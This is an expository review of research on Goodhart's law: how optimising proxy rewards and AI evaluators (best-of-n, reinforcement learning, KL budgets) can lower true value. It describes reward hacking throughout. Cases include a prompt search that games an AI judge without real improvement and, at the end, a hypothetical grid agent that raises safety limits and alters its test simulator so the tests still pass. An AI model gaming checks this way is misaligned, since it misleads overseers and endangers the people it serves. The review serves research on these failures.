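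Without independence, the winner can be far worse than a random draw. Thomas and Kwa illustrate this with an evaluator that scores every option worth 0 or more correctly. For an option with a negative value $v$, the evaluator is equally likely to add $v^2 - v$ to the true value or subtract it. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But an option worth −10 has an even chance of scoring 100, while a good option scores 100 only if it is worth 100.

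Suppose true values are equally likely to be positive or negative, and larger values in either direction are exponentially rarer, with a density of $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-|v|}$. Among a million options, the best is worth almost 14 on average, but the one with the highest score is worth about −13.

In that example the evaluator is much noisier about bad options than good ones, but the harm can grow without limit even when the noise has the same variance for both. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have an average of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, and differ only in having heavier tails for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal falls towards minus infinity. Measuring the evaluator's bias and variance for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

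Making an evaluator more accurate can even make the search worse. A comment under the essay gives an example in which true values have a standard deviation of 1 and errors a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, the best-looking of 1,000 options is worth 1.4 on average, and this grows without limit as the search widens. Now suppose the evaluator becomes perfect for all options worth less than −1 or more than 1. The excellent options no longer benefit from lucky errors, so mediocre options with lucky errors beat them. The winner among 1,000 is now worth only about 0.4, and however wide the search, its average value never gets above 1. (The comment guesses that the limit is 0, but it is 1.)

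El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case in which the dependence comes from feedback. An algorithm recommends content to a user, asks which way to adjust it, and changes its next recommendation accordingly. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The developers' test underestimates this drift but is otherwise correct. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 random settings for the size of the adjustment and found a correlation of 0.8 between the test score and the true result. The setting with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true result of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

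El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that errors can be heavy-tailed even when scores have a maximum, such as marks out of 10. The error is the score minus the true value, so a disastrous plan with an ordinary score has an enormous error. The danger then depends on how bad the worst options are and whether any of them can get top marks. They describe this part of their argument as speculative, since the goal and the error are clearly not independent here.

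### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

A proxy can also be harmful without any noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The machine measures those attributes perfectly, but all the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

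Their example is a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers use the sum of those two as the proxy. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and engagement but a lot of diversity and well-being. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system always uses the whole budget of 100.

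| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide at first, and true value rises from 16 to 20. After that, the system loses more in diversity and well-being than it gains elsewhere. The last step raises the proxy by 1 per cent but lowers true value by almost 2 points. Bob's travel plans followed the same pattern, saving a few minutes while becoming increasingly expensive and dangerous.

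Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising such a proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

That alone need not be bad, because the omitted attributes may not matter much. A second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if, roughly, no feasible gain in some attributes can make up for an unlimited loss in another. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be *compact*, that is, closed and bounded.) Under this condition, for any level of utility, maximising the proxy ends at or below that level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

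In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the first theorem but finds the condition in the second both too weak and too strong. His example is a world with two valuable features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below 0. Limited resources require that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. True value is $x + y$, which is highest when each feature is about 3.32. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

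This is a fall from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but a small improvement, from 4 to 4.25, if it started with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't separate harmful proxies from useful ones. It is also too strong because it rules out any value scale with a lowest point, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

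Neth's condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must eventually make things worse than doing nothing. The condition holds when the world starts with 3 of each feature and fails when it starts with 2. A university department that counts publications would meet the condition if no number of papers could make up for having no significant ones.

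This test is more useful than compactness because people can apply it without knowing the exact value of every state. They only need to judge whether losing some unmeasured thing entirely would be worse than the present. But the test covers only where the optimisation ends. Neth acknowledges that it doesn't show how soon the harm begins, and a system that stops early may do only good.

A reader commenting on Thomas and Kwa's essay also objects that the model leaves out improvements that require no trade-offs. Somebody who sleeps on the floor for no reason could switch to a bed and be better off without giving anything up. The real world contains a lot of this kind of waste, and removing it can improve both the attributes that the proxy measures and those it omits. This is a good reason to expect moderate optimisation to help. It is less reassuring about a very thorough search, which would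 use up these improvements and then continue with ones that do require trade-offs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the person keep changing the proxy, so that at any time the machine trades only the most valuable attributes against the least valuable and leaves the rest alone. They prove that this leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that it requires people to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and that they used a proxy because this was hard to do.

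### How a proxy and a goal separate at a boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that covers any reward, not just one that omits something. A *policy* is a rule for how an agent acts in each state. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These points form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction.

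If the proxy reward and the true reward point in different directions, but less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first also increases the true reward. When the optimiser reaches a face of the polytope, it can't go through, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still increases the proxy. That direction may reduce the true reward.

Suppose a walker wants to go north but heads north-east because their compass is off by 45 degrees. In an open field, every 100 metres of walking takes them 71 metres further north. Then they reach a long wall that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. They can still make progress north-east by following the wall east-south-east, but every 100 metres along it takes them only 38 metres further north-east and moves them 38 metres south. If the compass error had been less than 22.5 degrees, the walker would have turned the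 other way at the wall and kept moving north, so a slight increase in the error past that point sends them to the opposite end of the wall.

Karwowski and colleagues found the same kind of jump in a small example with two states and two actions. When the angle between the rewards passed a critical size, training ended at a different corner of the polytope. Their account also explains why the risk grows with more optimisation. Each time the path meets a new face, it turns closer to a right angle to the proxy's direction, so the proxy improves more slowly. A smaller disagreement between the rewards is then enough to make the true reward fall.

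Such a fall is possible but not certain. In the paper's tests with randomly generated rewards in small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. In many of the others, the faces of the polytope happened to deflect the optimiser in a direction that was still good for the true reward.

### When high scores and high value stay together

Heavy-tailed errors do not always ruin a search. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and goal among the top scores approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. This could happen in a search for scientific ideas or new companies, where a few successes are worth far more than the rest.

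The errors can even be as heavy-tailed as the goal if they stay in proportion to it. Suppose an evaluator never rates an option at more than three times its true value. An option with a score of 3 million is then worth at least 1 million, whatever the distributions look like. The errors can be enormous, but only on options that are very good.

Success on one measure can also cause success on another, so that the two are more closely linked at the extremes than among ordinary cases. Arnold Schwarzenegger's bodybuilding titles led to a documentary, the attention helped him get film roles, and his fame as an actor helped him become governor of California. A search for only the world's best bodybuilder would have found someone exceptional in two other fields. However, one case shows only that this can happen.

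The danger of selecting harder among plans and research proposals depends heavily on whether the best ones are also easy to check. Thomas and Kwa note that a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof however brilliant it is. They contrast this with having an AI write proposals for alignment research and picking the one that people rate highest. They say that this case requires a reason to think that the raters' errors are light-tailed, that training differs from simply selecting high scores, or that the errors depend on quality in a helpful way.

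Maier and colleagues doubt that such a reason will be available for general-purpose AI. They argue that the strong Goodhart effect is a plausible default, because an objective meant to capture human preferences leaves errors free to grow in many dimensions. They add that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, since that would require knowing the distribution of the errors and therefore the true goal.

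The second claim is more secure than the first. The theorems behind the first concern particular families of distributions, mostly with independent errors, and Maier and colleagues do not measure the tails of any real evaluator. But even the simplest example above shows how hard it is to find the turning point. The evaluator was exactly right about 999 options in 1,000, and the winner's score kept rising while its true value fell from 2.3 to 0.9. Someone could have noticed the fall only by judging the winners with a method that did not share the evaluator's mistake.

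## How the number of options relates to optimisation pressure

The number of options that exist, the number a search scores, and the *optimisation pressure* it applies are three different quantities, though discussions of large searches often mix them up. Optimisation pressure is how far selection moves the choice away from the base distribution. There are about $10^{940}$ texts of 200 tokens. Drawing one of them from a language model and using it applies no pressure, because it involves no selection. Drawing 1,000 and keeping the one with the highest score applies a moderate amount, even though the search scores almost none of the texts that exist. Only an exhaustive search makes full use of the size of the space.

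### Measuring pressure in bits

In a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed to measure an optimiser by how improbable its result would be without it. Take the option that the search returned, and ask how likely a single random draw would be to do at least as well. Then

$$\text{bits} = -\log_2 P(\text{a random draw scores at least as high}).$$

If one random draw in 1,024 would do as well as the option the search chose, the search applied 10 bits of optimisation pressure. Each further bit halves the share of draws that would do as well.

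The answer depends on which distribution the random draws come from. Any readable paragraph is extremely improbable among random strings of tokens but ordinary among a language model's usual outputs. The review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore fixes a default distribution, which can describe what happens if the agent does nothing. For studying the dangers of argmax, the natural default is the base distribution, because developers can most easily test an evaluator on ordinary outputs.

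One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. Another distinguished power, which is visible in the result, from effort, which depends on how the search works and which that reader calls "pressure". The measure does leave out effort, but a bizarre option is just as dangerous whether the search took little effort or a lot to reach it.

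A more serious drawback is that the measure counts luck as optimisation. A single random draw scores at least 1 bit half the time, and 1.44 bits on average.

### Measuring pressure as KL divergence

KL divergence avoids this problem because it describes the whole selection procedure instead of one result. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the base probability of option $x$, and $\pi(x)$ the probability that the procedure returns it. Then

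$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The ratio is the factor by which selection has made an option more likely. The formula averages the logarithm of that factor over the options the procedure returns. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case in which the two measures are closely related. Suppose someone keeps drawing options until one falls into a target set with base probability $p$. Every option in the set becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the divergence is $-\ln p$. If the target is the best 1 in 1,024, the divergence is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits.

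### The pressure of best-of-n

For best-of-n, the divergence follows from a short calculation. Replace each option's score with its rank $u$, the fraction of the base distribution that scores lower. If there are no ties, the rank of a random draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of $n$ draws has a rank of at most $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$. The density of the winner's rank is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, and

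$$D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du.$$

The last integral equals $-1/n$, which gives

$$D = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this is about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. Once $n$ is large, doubling the number of draws adds only about 0.7 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is an upper limit on the divergence, though many papers have treated it as exact. In its example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples are drawn, selection can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

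The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to be drawn twice. If no output has a base probability above $\delta$, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With 1,000 draws and no output more likely than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Long answers from a language model may well meet this condition, unlike one-word answers. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same formula in another way and shows that it is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs have the same score.

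Mroueh also bounds how far a given amount of pressure can raise the average score. Suppose extreme scores under the base distribution are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then no procedure with divergence $D$ can raise the average score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. For 5.9 nats, the limit is 3.4 standard deviations. If scores are normal, the best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-n raises the average score almost as much as its divergence allows.

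### Why other searches need fewer evaluations

Best-of-n is an inefficient way to apply a lot of pressure, because each draw is independent of earlier results. Suppose an option consists of 200 switches, the base distribution sets each one on or off with equal probability, and the score is the number of switches in the right position. Finding the perfect setting amounts to 200 bits of pressure. There are about $10^{60}$ settings, so random sampling would need about that many draws. A search that flips one switch at a time, and keeps the change if the score rises, finds the perfect setting in 201 evaluations. Best-of-n would apply about 6 bits with the same number of evaluations.

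A search can do even better with the *gradient*, the list of how quickly the score changes with each input. If the 200 switches were dials that could also stop between on and off, the gradient would show which way to turn all of them at once, whereas a score is only a single number. According to the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), calculating a gradient takes roughly as much computation as evaluating the function once.

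*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of limited steepness in $d$ dimensions. It proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, any method that sees only the function's values needs about $d$ times as many evaluations as a gradient method. The difference could be enormous for neural networks, which can have billions of adjustable parameters, although the functions that arise in training them are not generally bowl-shaped.

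Both shortcuts depend on the score rewarding partial progress. If only one setting of the switches scored anything, as with a combination lock, flipping them one at a time would be hardly better than guessing, and there would be no slope to follow. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay notes that climbing a single hill is easier than finding the highest of many peaks, but that both searches achieve the same number of bits if the two summits are equally rare.

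In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), Clark, Vicol and colleagues compared the two kinds of search by training the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of animals that a neural network would rate as attractive. Following the network's gradient raised the score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning method that used only the ratings. The images improved at first, but eventually the model kept producing nearly the same high-scoring image. According to *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), using such gradients without overoptimisation is still "an open problem".

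Some evaluators, such as human judges and most test suites, don't supply a gradient. Reinforcement learning can still build up a lot of optimisation pressure against them, because each training step starts from the previous step's model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when nothing limited it. In experiments OpenAI describes, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per answer to reach 10 nats and about 29 trillion to reach 30. With quadratic growth, training would need only about 1.7 times as many steps to reach 30 nats as to reach 10.

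Ten nats of reinforcement learning are not necessarily equivalent to 10 nats of best-of-n. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Training can increase the divergence by changing a model's style in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true objective. The measure works much better within a single method, where they found that it gave regular, predictable curves.

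### Where the size of the space matters

The best-of-n formula depends on the number of draws but not on the number of options. Taking the best of 1,000 draws applies 5.9 nats of optimisation pressure whether the space contains a trillion equally likely options or $10^{940}$. Adding options doesn't make best-of-n more likely to find an exploit unless it increases the exploits' share of the base distribution.

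The number of options sets an upper limit on the optimisation pressure. A procedure that always returns one particular option has a divergence of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that option's base probability. This is 1 bit for two equally likely options and about 3,120 bits for $10^{940}$ equally likely texts. A larger space can also contain rarer exploits, which an exhaustive search will find but a modest sample almost never will.

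If an exploit has a base probability of one in a million, the earlier formula for rare errors gives the chance that a search will find it.

| Draws | Pressure in nats | Chance that the exploit appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 15.1 | 99.995% |
| Exhaustive search | 13.8 (if the exploit wins) | 100% |

The last row has less pressure than the one above it because the formula assumes that the same option is rarely drawn twice. In ten million draws the exploit would appear about ten times, so if it has the highest score, the true divergence cannot exceed 13.8 nats.

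If the exploit's probability were $10^{-30}$, even a billion draws would find it with a probability of only $10^{-21}$. An exhaustive search would find it with certainty, and a search that climbs step by step could also find it if the score rises along the way. Knowing that the model would almost never write something is therefore a good reason to expect it not to appear in a few samples, but a poor reason to expect a thorough search to miss it.

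It is also a poor argument about training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model normally gives every allowed text some positive probability, even texts that sampling would never produce in practice. Training can raise the probability of such a text until it becomes common.

### An example with three answers

The economist Joshua Gans describes a small example that lets readers follow optimisation pressure and true value together. A model can give three possible answers to a question, and an evaluator scores each one on a mixture of its true value and an irrelevant feature that the evaluator mistakes for quality.

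| Answer | Base probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a reinforcement learning example in which the evaluator looks reliable in ordinary use. Across the base distribution, its scores correlate at 0.88 with true value, and it ranks the two common answers correctly. Its only serious mistake is ranking a rare, poor answer slightly above the good one. As training becomes more aggressive, the average true value of the model's answers falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

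Best-of-n has the same limit, but it improves the result first. It returns the mediocre answer only if all $n$ draws are mediocre, which has probability $0.49^n$. It avoids the exploit only if none of the draws contains it, which has probability $0.98^n$. In the remaining cases it returns the good answer. The average true value is therefore

$$0.6 \cdot 0.49^n + 0.9\,(0.98^n - 0.49^n) + 0.4\,(1 - 0.98^n) = 0.4 + 0.5 \cdot 0.98^n - 0.3 \cdot 0.49^n.$$

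| Draws | Chance of returning the exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value | Exact pressure in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 | 0.82 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 | 3.10 |
| Limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

The best number of draws is four. A fifth draw makes the mediocre answer 2.9 percentage points less likely, but it makes the exploit 1.8 points more likely. The exploit is worth 0.5 less than the good answer, and the mediocre answer is worth 0.3 less, so the fifth draw loses slightly more than it gains. From 19 draws on, the result is worse than a single random answer, while the proxy score continues to rise.

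The space has only three options, so a small space does not protect against an exploit that is common enough. The turning point depends on how rare the exploit is. If its base probability were one in a million, with the other two answers still equally likely, the best number of draws would be 19 and the average true value would be almost exactly 0.9. The average would then decline very slowly, to 0.895 at 10,000 draws, and would fall below that of a random answer only after about 357,000. By then the pressure would be 4.0 nats, compared with 1.1 in the original example.

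### When a little pressure does a lot of harm

More optimisation pressure is usually more dangerous because, with more draws, best-of-n more often picks answers unlike those on which the reward model was accurate (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026, *From Curiosity to Caution*). But if an evaluator is badly wrong about a common kind of answer, even slight pressure can do damage.

Wahi gives a counterexample to the idea that a larger distance from the base distribution always means a larger overestimate. The base distribution gives three outputs equal probability, and all three have a true value of 0. The evaluator scores the second output as 1 and the others correctly. One procedure changes the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and another to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267. The first has a divergence of 0.280 nats and an average overestimate of 0.15, while the second has a divergence of only 0.013 nats but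 an average overestimate of 0.4, because it raises the probability of the output that the evaluator gets wrong.

Nothing gets worse in that example, since all the outputs are equally worthless. Wahi's other example does show a loss of true value. A model has five possible outputs, and a random one is worth 0.31 on average. Evaluator A overrates two rare outputs. Evaluator B gives the highest score to the most common output, which has a base probability of one half and no value.

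With eight draws, best-of-n raises the average true value to 0.68 under evaluator A but lowers it to about 0.003 under evaluator B, even though the optimisation pressure is 1.1 nats under A and less than 0.7 under B. Under evaluator B, selection lowers the true value from the second draw onwards, so no amount of selection is safe. Under evaluator A, the true value declines after eight draws and eventually falls to 0.1.

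If the evaluator's errors are bounded, a small KL divergence limits how much selection can change the average error. Wahi shows that the change is at most $M\sqrt{D/2}$, where $M$ is the difference between the largest and smallest errors and $D$ is the divergence in nats. At 0.02 nats this limit is a tenth of $M$, which is useful. At 2 nats, which is about best-of-20, it equals $M$ and rules nothing out. A cap on $n$ or on KL divergence therefore protects against rare exploits much better than against common mistakes.

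Even the guarantee for small divergences disappears if errors have no upper limit. Raising an exploit's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent, while keeping the other options in the same proportions, produces a divergence of only 0.08 nats. If the evaluator gives the exploit a score of a million, the average score rises by about 10,000, although 99 per cent of the outputs are still ordinary. This is why a penalty on KL divergence can fail in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues analysed.

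The result depends on the quality of the evaluator as well as the pressure on it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the joint effect of the KL budget and the amount of preference data.

Developers also cannot judge the pressure from the size of the change they make. Wahi notes that a one-line instruction can alter a language model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition to its prompt may do little. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic search changed a prompt so that the model's explanations used the vocabulary an AI judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

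## How much an objective must say before it is safe to maximise

A proxy that contains more information about what people want should be safe to optimise harder. Two results from 2026 quantify this. The first gives an upper limit on how much true value a developer can gain from a given number of human comparisons. The second gives the least information an objective must contain before a perfect maximiser can safely pursue it.

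### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and picks the better one. Aouad and colleagues treat the true rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the responses suitable as answers, so $p$ is a rough measure of how widely a comparison applies. A developer who has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats can raise the average true reward by at most

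$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The term in $K$ is Mroueh's limit from the previous section. The term in $M$ comes from counting the compared responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about the rest, so choosing one of the rest gains nothing on average. Only about $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the current prompt. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could do no better than take the best of $2pM$ normal draws.

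Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and $p$ is 1 per cent. About 6,000 of the compared responses suit each prompt, so the ceiling is $4.2\sigma$. The formula slightly overestimates it, since the best of 6,000 normal draws averages $3.7\sigma$. The two terms are equal at 8.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 16,000 draws. More pressure can't raise the ceiling.

| Comparisons | Ceiling on the gain | Pressure at which the data becomes the limit | Draws in best-of-n |
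|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $2.9\sigma$ | 4.1 nats | 165 |
| 30,000 | $3.6\sigma$ | 6.4 nats | 1,600 |
| 300,000 | $4.2\sigma$ | 8.7 nats | 16,000 |
| 3,000,000 | $4.7\sigma$ | 11.0 nats | 163,000 |
| 30,000,000 | $5.2\sigma$ | 13.3 nats | 1.6 million |

Ten times as much data justifies about ten times as many draws, but the ceiling rises by only half a standard deviation or so.

Whether true reward falls once the developer passes this point depends on how the developer turns comparisons into scores, and the theorem does not imply that it will. If the developer applies the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse with an accurate prior, further optimization brings no benefit but does no harm.

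Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling when $M$ is very large. Their method compares every pair within one fixed set of responses and picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the set contains 774 responses, of which about eight suit any given prompt, so the gain in the example is only about $1.4\sigma$.

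### Testing the prediction on reward models

Testing the formula required the true reward of every response, so Aouad and colleagues used the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. Another model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the large reward model picked the better response in 300 pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts, each proxy picked the response it scored highest from up to 8,192 responses. They recorded each proxy's peak, the highest average true reward it reached at any number of responses.

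When the comparisons contained no errors, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak ($R^2$). For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2 per cent, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57 per cent and one in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80 per cent. An idealised form of reinforcement learning gave almost the same results as best-of-n. When random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons, $R^2$ fell to about 95 or 96 per cent.

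This is good evidence that more comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because a line in $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. Each line also has two free parameters, so a good fit does not show whether the ceiling is at the predicted height.

The explanation behind the formula is even less secure. The final test used new prompts, so the proxies had not been trained on any comparisons involving responses to them. Taken literally, the theory predicts that the proxies would gain nothing. They did gain, because neural networks generalise from one response to similar ones, and the theory represents all of this generalisation with the single number $p$.

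### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe to maximise exactly. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

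The theorem compares following an uninformed policy with maximising an uninformed objective. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. $V_0$ is the best expected true reward achievable by a policy that reflects no information about the environment or about what people value. A superintelligent robot that understands its environment perfectly and maximises a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. $\bar V$ is the expected true reward from maximising the best uninformed objective, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward.

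Marklund and colleagues put all rewards between −1 and 1 and assume that $\bar V$ is at least 0. They focus on cases where $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are close to 0 and $V_0$ is much higher. They choose a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, and call an outcome catastrophic if its expected true reward is below $V^\dagger$.

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might turn out to be in. Let $\alpha$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If maximising the proxy $\hat r$ gives an expected true reward of at least $V^\dagger$, then

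$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\, D\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

The left side is the *mutual information* between the true reward function $r^*$ and the proxy. It measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true rewards, and it can't exceed the length of the message the designer uses to describe them. On the right, $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and $D$ is the KL divergence, also in bits.

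### A contingency plan with a million entries

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem in which every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in a million is attainable, both chosen at random. The designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable.

Suppose all the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. The designer fixes the proxy, and then one group is drawn at random to be the only outcomes the agent can attain. The agent chooses the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. For the agent's choice to be safe half the time, the top-scoring outcome must be safe in about half of the groups.

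A blind choice would be safe in only one group in 1,000. Raising the chance from 0.001 to 0.5 takes at least

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.001}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.999}\approx 4 \text{ bits}$$

for each group. Information about one group is no help with another, because the rewards are independent, so the designer needs about 4 million bits in total. Describing half the groups perfectly and ignoring the rest would cost more, about 5 million bits, because each further increase in certainty is more expensive than the last.

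The designer is in effect writing a contingency plan. One safe outcome would be enough if the designer knew it was attainable. Otherwise the plan must list enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be attainable.

| Highest attainability | Least information | Equivalent file size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits | 500 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits | 0.5 gigabytes |
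| 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion bits | 0.5 terabytes |

These figures are for $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$. Lowering the second number to a millionth only raises the requirement per group from 4 bits to 9. Whether the requirement is modest or impossible therefore depends almost entirely on attainability.

Existing reward models would meet some of these requirements but not others. A comparison has two possible answers, so it supplies at most one bit, and the 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' experiment supply at most 300,000 bits. Those alone would be too few for an attainability of one in a million. But a reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, which also contains information about what people value. A firmer limit is the model's size in memory. A model with 4 billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 64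 billion bits, which is enough for an attainability of one in a billion but not one in a trillion.

### Are good outcomes really so hard to attain?

Marklund and colleagues apply the theorem to an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An outcome here is the complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might fill terabytes. No policy is likely to produce any particular record exactly, so attainability is tiny. They therefore conclude that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of entries.

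The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that a blackout on Tuesday is bad gives no information about whether one on Wednesday is bad. But the people who run the grid do not care about individual records. A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by grouping outcomes into *cells*. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The same bound holds, with $\alpha$ replaced by the attainability of the most attainable cell.

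Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. If so, a cell is no easier to reach than any one of its members. This assumption is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The cell then has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6. A broad cell such as "the grid keeps running much as it does now" is almost always attainable, since leaving the grid alone is usually enough.

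This does not make such an objective easy to write. The second theorem assumes the cell boundaries are known, but a designer has to describe them in terms a computer can measure. In the grid example, the proxy counts outages and checks whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent raises the limits. It also alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid now looks healthy on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has increased. Naming the right category may take only a few bits, but defining it so that nothing else qualifies could take far more, and neither theorem gives the number.

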